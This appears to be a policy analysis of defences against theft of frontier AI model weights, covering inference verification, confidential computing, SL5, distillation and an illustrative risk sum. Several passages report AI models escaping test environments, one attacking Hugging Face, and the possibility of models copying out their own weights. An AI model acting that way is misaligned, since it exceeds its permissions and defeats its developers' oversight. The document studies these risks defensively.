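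Inference verification makes it much slower to steal data by hiding it in a model's answers. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each at random from a list of likely ones, and a starting number called a seed determines the random choices. If the developer records the seed, a separate, isolated machine can run the model on the same question and check whether each token matches the one it should have chosen. Results still differ occasionally between machines that haven't been tampered with, because chips round numbers slightly differently, so a thief can hide data only in those rare differences. Checking an answer also takes less computer time than writing it, because the second machine can process the finished answer all at once.

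Rinberg and colleagues tested this on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, the thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic, which would stretch the one-day theft to more than 200 days. That is longer than the four-month open-weight lag, so by the time the copy was complete, anyone could download an equally good model. If the lag were 12 months, the thief would still have the stolen model for more than five months before an equally good one was openly available. A rival developer would also lose much of the benefit. In tlevin's example of a race, the leader needs eight months to finish, and the rival would wait more than six and a half months for the stolen model.

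The method is untested against real attackers, and the largest models have about a hundred times as many parameters as those in the test. It also protects only the servers that handle customer requests, so a thief might instead take a backup copy or break into the training cluster. Still, it is one of the few measures that could hinder states without slowing researchers much, and a developer could try it on part of its traffic first.

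Slowing a theft is most useful if somebody notices it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Claude had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a review. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model how a defender should divide money between finding weaknesses early and repairing them after an attack. They find that faster repair can be worth paying for even if it only shortens a break-in. Their model concerns attacks on AI systems in use. The result doesn't carry over to weights once a thief has a full copy, because the developer can't take it back. Spending on quick response therefore works best alongside measures that slow copying.

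*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems from a misconfigured test environment. Network isolation, limits on outgoing data and closer monitoring make it harder for a model to attack outside systems or copy out its own weights. That is a reason to adopt these measures even if no human ever tries to steal the weights.

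### Protecting weights in use, and SL5

Developers can encrypt stored weights, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the hardware, which even the machine's administrator can't read. This protection matters more as developers rent chips from more companies. Anthropic's risk report lists the uneven security of its computing providers as one reason theft is getting harder to prevent. The intruder who got incomplete weights from Fireworks AI, a hosting company, might have got only encrypted data if it had used confidential computing throughout. Someone who can tamper with the chips may still be able to steal the weights.

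In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible AI security projects. Fourteen of them scored the projects at a workshop, and seven others assessed how hard each would be. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights came eighth. Neither was among the ten most cost-effective projects, while government-supported background checks for staff came tenth. "Cost" in this ranking includes organisational effort, and the score also reflects how much work others are already doing, so a low rank doesn't mean a measure is expensive to buy.

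The ranking has two weaknesses as a guide to the next measure. First, standards for expert break-in tests ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests. Gekker and colleagues disclose this connection, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Second, the experts scored projects for their effect on security, but someone worried about racing also needs to know how the extra security would affect the race.

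SL5 is a different kind of project because it involves rebuilding much of how a company works. Jeffrey's rough guess was that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He also cited RAND's suggestion that the research might take five years. He used the F-35 fighter to show how hard it is to secure a long chain of suppliers. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the designs alone, and China stole many of them, partly by breaking into less secure contractors first.

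AI Lab Watch proposes a first stage in which a company prepares to switch on SL5 quickly but doesn't yet work under its restrictions. AI may soon do some security work, such as finding flaws in code, so the company would start with the parts that AI can't speed up much, which probably include constructing a building. This avoids most of the slowdown until the protection is needed, but a rival government may still respond if it sees the preparations.

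None of the five measures stops distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, who were using Claude's answers to improve Alibaba's models. Anthropic now has a small model rewrite some of the text that Claude produces between steps of a task. In its tests, this made copies clearly worse at coding and hacking, with mixed results for biology. As distillation gets harder, stealing weights becomes more attractive by comparison, which Anthropic also expects. Anyone funding better defences against distillation should therefore expect more attempts to steal weights.

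### Stopping criminals without affecting states

Several of these measures would keep out criminals but do little to stop a good intelligence service. They have little effect on a race between states unless the criminals would have sold what they stole to one of those states. In the earlier example, the winner was 12 months ahead but could expect to keep the lead for an average of only seven months, because a rival state had an even chance of copying its model after two months.

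Suppose that a gang has a separate 10% chance of stealing the model and, in the worst case, always sells it to the rival, which gets it as quickly as if it had stolen the model itself. The rival's total chance of getting the model is then 55%, and the winner can expect six and a half months alone. If the measure cuts the gang's chance to 4%, the rival's total chance falls to 52% and the winner gains about nine days alone. Stopping half of the rival's own thefts instead would add two and a quarter months. So even if every stolen model ended up with the rival, a measure against criminals would do little to make winning more attractive.

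It would do just as little to protect the leader's time for safety work. Someone who wants a measure mainly for tlevin's reason needs one that works against states.

### A sum with invented numbers

One calculation can combine the effects on misuse, racing and restraint. The inputs below are all invented to show which ones matter. Risks are in percentage points, and the calculation assumes that the two kinds of catastrophe never happen together.

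A measure cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 4%, and 5% of thefts lead to a catastrophe. The risk from misuse therefore falls from 0.5 points to 0.2. The race carries a risk of 20 points. The measure adds 0.2 points because winning is worth more, and removes 0.4 because the leader has a safer lead. There is also a 2% chance that the developer holds back completely and nobody else builds the model, in which case both risks disappear. Better security lowers this chance to 1%. The total is

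*total risk = (1 − chance of holding back) × (misuse risk + race risk)*

| | Before | After | After, if a safer lead doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Race risk | 20 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Chance of holding back | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Total risk | 20.09 | 19.80 | 20.20 |
| Total counting misuse alone | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The measure removes more than half of the risk from misuse but only a little of the total risk. If the safer lead has no benefit, the measure slightly increases total risk.

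Whether the measure raises or lowers total risk therefore depends on the benefit of a safer lead. With the other numbers unchanged, the measure breaks even if that benefit is about 0.11 points. The figure of 0.4 could come from a measure that prevents a rival's theft in 4% of cases, if each prevented theft lowers the race risk by ten points because the leader has time to be careful. If only half of leaders would use the time that way, the benefit is 0.2 points and the total is 20.00, still an improvement. If only a quarter would, the total is 20.10, just above where it started. A measure against states therefore needs some assurance about how the leader will use the time.

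Losing one point of restraint means the remaining danger happens in one more case out of a hundred. If that danger is 0.2 points of misuse, the loss adds 0.002 points, too little to notice. If it is about 20 points, mostly from racing, the loss adds 0.2, as much as the extra value of winning adds. Together these two effects outweigh the 0.3 points of misuse that the measure prevents, but neither does alone. Even without any help from a safer lead, the total would fall to 19.99 if restraint stayed at 2%, or to 20.00 if winning became no more valuable.

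The size of the race risk matters for the same reason. Suppose that a safer lead doesn't help, and that the extra value of winning always adds 1% to the race risk. The measure is then worthwhile if the race risk is below about 14.7 points, and harmful above that. Two people who agree on a security measure's effects could still disagree about whether to adopt it, because one thinks the race is twice as dangerous as the other does.

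Some people will also put the misuse risk much lower. Habryka gave biological risks almost no weight compared with extinction. If misuse gets no weight, the measure leaves the total at 19.60, because the safer lead almost exactly offsets the lost restraint and the more valuable prize. Without the lead effect, the total rises to 20.00.

A measure that stops only criminals depends less on these guesses. It reduces misuse by the same 0.3 points and leaves the race risk at 20. If restraint also stays at 2%, the total is 19.80, the same as for the measure that affects the race. If restraint falls to 1%, the total is 20.00, which is still better than doing nothing. This measure also avoids the two race effects, which are hard to estimate. An error of 0.3 points in them, or 1.5% of the race risk, would cancel the whole benefit of the measure that affects the race.

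The sum leaves out the risk that a rival attacks a project it can no longer steal from. For a measure against theft by states, that risk belongs in the race risk, and 0.3 points of it would cancel the benefit. The sum also leaves out the measure's financial cost and its effect on the speed of research. Slowing every developer a little might reduce the danger, but slowing only the most careful one might increase it.

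### Common errors

People on both sides of this dispute reason from an extreme to the next step. Jordan infers from his two imaginary worlds that each step towards security encourages racing. AI Lab Watch similarly judges SL3 or SL4 very inadequate because either leaves much more risk than perfect security would. That may be true, but no developer can choose perfect security next year. A developer at SL2 has to decide whether SL3 is worth the cost, and knowing how far SL3 is from perfect security doesn't help with that decision. AI Lab Watch also thinks that most of the benefit requires SL5. This is plausible for a race against a top intelligence service, but most people who would misuse a model are much weaker attackers.

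Treating all attackers as one group causes a similar problem. The chance of theft in the sum combines separate chances for gangs, employees, companies and states, and a measure may change only one of them. The 10% for criminals does not predict how a foreign government will behave. Attackers' abilities also change over time. If AI gives a lone hacker the abilities of a state team, a measure bought to stop criminals may stop only some of them a year later, and a developer that wants the same protection will have to keep paying for more security.

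The value of a security level depends on when it is reached, which is easy to overlook. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so a facility that takes two to five years to build will open too late to protect the models on sale today. Its usefulness will depend on what developers have trained by the time it opens, at the end of 2028 at the earliest, and on whether rivals have already copied the important models. If a government waits for proof of danger before it starts building, the result could be Greenblatt's scenario, in which the lockdown comes just after the crucial theft.

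A limit on outgoing data, by contrast, can be ready within months and protect the next release. A developer could tighten such controls around each release, when a theft would do the most harm, and relax them afterwards. Its researchers would then lose less time than if the strictest rules applied all year.
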